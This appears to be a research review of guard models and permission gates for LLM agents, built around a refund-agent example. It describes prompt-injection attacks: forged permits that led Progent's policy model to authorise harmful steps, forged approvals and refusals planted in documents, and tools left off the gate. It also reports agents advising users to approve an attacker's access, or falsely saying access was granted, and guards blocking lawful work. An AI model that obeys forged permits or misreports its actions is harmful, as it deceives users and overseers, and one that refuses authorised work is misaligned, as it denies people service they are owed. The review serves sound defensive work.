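A guard model, which reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it, is useful only if it blocks unauthorised actions and still allows the same actions when somebody has authorised them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both in 50 scenarios. Each scenario keeps one action fixed and changes the evidence about whether it is allowed, so a model that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a delegation is active but not after someone has withdrawn it.

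The researchers tested eight configurations on 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes. Nemotron allowed 58 of the forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which classifies harmful content and does not use the permission rules, allowed 72. A model that is good at recognising dangerous text can therefore still be almost useless at checking authority.

A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that evaluate written access rules. The table also includes pairs of reviewers that both had to approve a request.

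| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the larger Qwen model's only wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests. Adding the smaller Qwen model blocked 109 lawful requests and prevented no wrong approvals.

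OpenFGA and Cedar can answer all of these requests themselves, and the researchers used those answers as the reference. An organisation whose rules are in such a system should let it decide instead of a model. Guard models make more sense for permissions that exist only in ordinary prose, where the evidence for using them comes from the smaller test. That test was too easy to separate the best models, with two perfect scores on its 160 cases. The models also had to judge what the evidence in each case allowed, not whether an attacker had written it.

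A guard model can also look strict when it is failing. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed structured review, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers in each run were unreadable, and the system blocked the action each time. It allowed only one or two forbidden actions per run, but also only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones. Forcing the output into a valid format made every answer readable, and the model then allowed 68 or 69 lawful actions and up to six forbidden ones. Developers should therefore count failed reviews separately from refusals.

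### Effects that never reach the gate

A gate covers only the actions that pass through it. *AGATE* (2026) points out that a check in the harness may cover a tool call but not what happens afterwards in another program or a remote service. In the shop, the agent might have permission to mark an order as returned, and the warehouse software might then refund the customer automatically. The gate would check only the change to the order, which looks harmless. An attacker can also spread a harmful action over several steps that each look legitimate.

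Developers can also leave a tool off the gate's list. In Leong's sandbox trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that the gate did not cover. Nothing ran, because the tool was not really there. In another test, a misleading signed record requested an action that the gate did not cover. The call reached the tool in 38% of trials with GPT-4.1-mini and in every trial with GPT-4.1-nano.

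The best remedy is to put the check as close as possible to what it protects. Rathee and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks a command to delete files but allows a harmlessly named script containing the same command. In Pincer, the operating system checks every access to a file, whichever program makes it. If only the gate holds the key to the shop's payment account, as Kodathala recommends, the warehouse software has to go through the gate as well.

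An authenticated channel does not stop the agent from writing harmful advice. In 53 of Hossen's runs, the gate blocked the agent from granting access to the user's account. In 49 of them, the agent's final answer still advised the user to approve the access review, and in two more it wrongly stated that the access had been approved. A user who follows this advice gives the attacker a genuine approval. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful text as a limit of every defence that checks only actions.

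Hossen recommends that the service report its decisions directly to the user, and that developers treat the agent's summary as text an attacker may have influenced. For the refund agent, the shop's own system should notify the customer and the manager of what happened to a refund. The agent could still give harmful advice about something the shop's system does not record.

### Forged refusals

Someone who cannot obtain a payment may still be able to stop one. For example, they might falsely write in an order's notes that the shop has frozen refunds to the customer. If the agent accepts restrictions from unauthenticated text, it will refuse a refund that the customer is owed.

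Safin and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, although they used a forged approval. They planted it in a document that one agent retrieved and summarised for the Validator, which this time was a working language model. The Validator then treated many legitimate tasks as suspicious, blocking 49% of them with the Executor's two checks on and 59% with them off. The checks cannot explain this difference, because they run only after the Validator approves a task. The Validator's decisions also varied considerably between runs. It never approved an unsafe task, so the attacker gained no access but stopped about half of the legitimate tasks.

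The researchers then added an Observer, another call to the same model that removes claims of earlier approval from the summary before the Validator reads it. With the Observer in place, the share of legitimate tasks that were blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The Validator also began to approve about 4% of unsafe tasks, but the Executor refused to carry them out. An imperfect Observer is acceptable here because it only keeps legitimate tasks from being blocked, and the gate still protects the database.

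The false approval was easy to recognise, however. In a separate test, the Observer correctly classified all 60 clean cases and all 60 altered ones. It would probably miss a subtler claim more often. The researchers did not test false refusals.

The shop can treat a claimed refusal much like a claimed approval. If the agent reads that refunds are frozen, the harness should query the policy engine, which records genuine refusals. If the engine has no such record, the harness can send the case to a member of staff, so the false note delays the refund but doesn't cancel it. An attacker could still overwhelm the staff with false notes. An attacker could also stop every refund by cutting the connection between the gate and the engine, since the gate blocks refunds whenever a check fails. Leong notes that the prototype's tests did not cover this kind of disruption.

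### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most tests of a defence use attacks that predate it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such tests made in-prompt defences look much better than they were. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who tailored attacks to twelve such defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

To see whether a gate would do better, the researchers attacked Progent, in which code checks each tool call against a policy that a model writes. The model can also extend the policy after reading tool results, which makes it an obvious target. The adaptive attack gave this model a forged permit, presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in three AgentDojo applications, averaged over three runs.

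| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse overall than the standard one. The researchers suggest that the reassuring wording meant for the policy model also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The small rise in banking could be due to chance.

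This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tested only one attack template and eight user tasks per application, and they used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the policies. They also work for a company that builds agent-security tools, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. Progent did much worse in the compaction study, where a summary containing the attacker's text replaced the user's message. The adaptive test also left out attacks that use only permitted actions, which were the ones that succeeded in Leong's trials. A shop with a fixed refund policy avoids the risk that a model will be misled into writing a bad one, but it must still consider what an attacker could do within the rules.

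### The cost in useful work

People often object that gates block too much. Jing and colleagues point out that if a gate keeps refusing legitimate requests, people may switch it off or give the agent broader permissions. The table compares the measured effects on useful work. The figures for CaMeL, a system that runs the agent's plan as code and tracks where each value came from, are from its authors, as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues.

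| Defence | What the researchers counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 45% | 27% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks completed | 84% | 77% |
| Kodathala's list of known payees | Ordinary banking tasks completed | 100% | 80% |
| Data gate by Millstone and colleagues | Requested tasks completed | 79% | 61% |
| Hossen's authority envelope | Actions that the user asked for completed | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |

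The tasks and models differ, so the table does not rank the defences. The gate was also supposed to stop some of the lost work, particularly in the test by Millstone and colleagues. But the objection has some support, because four of the five defences reduced the number of completed tasks.

How far the task completion rate falls depends heavily on the kind of work. With Progent, it fell from 48% to 21% in Slack and from 56% to 29% in the email and calendar tasks. In banking it stayed at 32%, while the rate of successful attacks fell from 19% to about 2%. Rules for payments are comparatively easy to write, because the amount and the recipient are specific values. It is much harder to say in advance which messages an assistant may need to read or send.

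Checking takes little computation when ordinary code does it, and more when a model has to write or interpret the policy. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in the test by Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Pincer used two to three times as many tokens as the simpler designs it was compared with, which used two to five times as many as an agent with no check. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce token use by handling several requests together and summarising what the twin has learned.

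A newer design may largely avoid these drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) fixes the tools, argument values and budget that a task may use, and ordinary code checks each call against them. If the task needs something unforeseen, the system reviews it once and handles later calls of the same kind in code. The paper reports almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, better task completion under attack and much less overhead than CaMeL. These results still need independent confirmation.

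The objection is weak for the refund agent. The shop already requires a manager's approval above 200 pounds, so a gate that enforces this rule blocks few payments the shop would have wanted, and staff can handle the exceptions. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose coding agent, whose user may not know which files or commands a task will need. The developer of such an agent has to choose between interrupting the user more often and letting the model decide on the user's behalf and accepting its mistakes.
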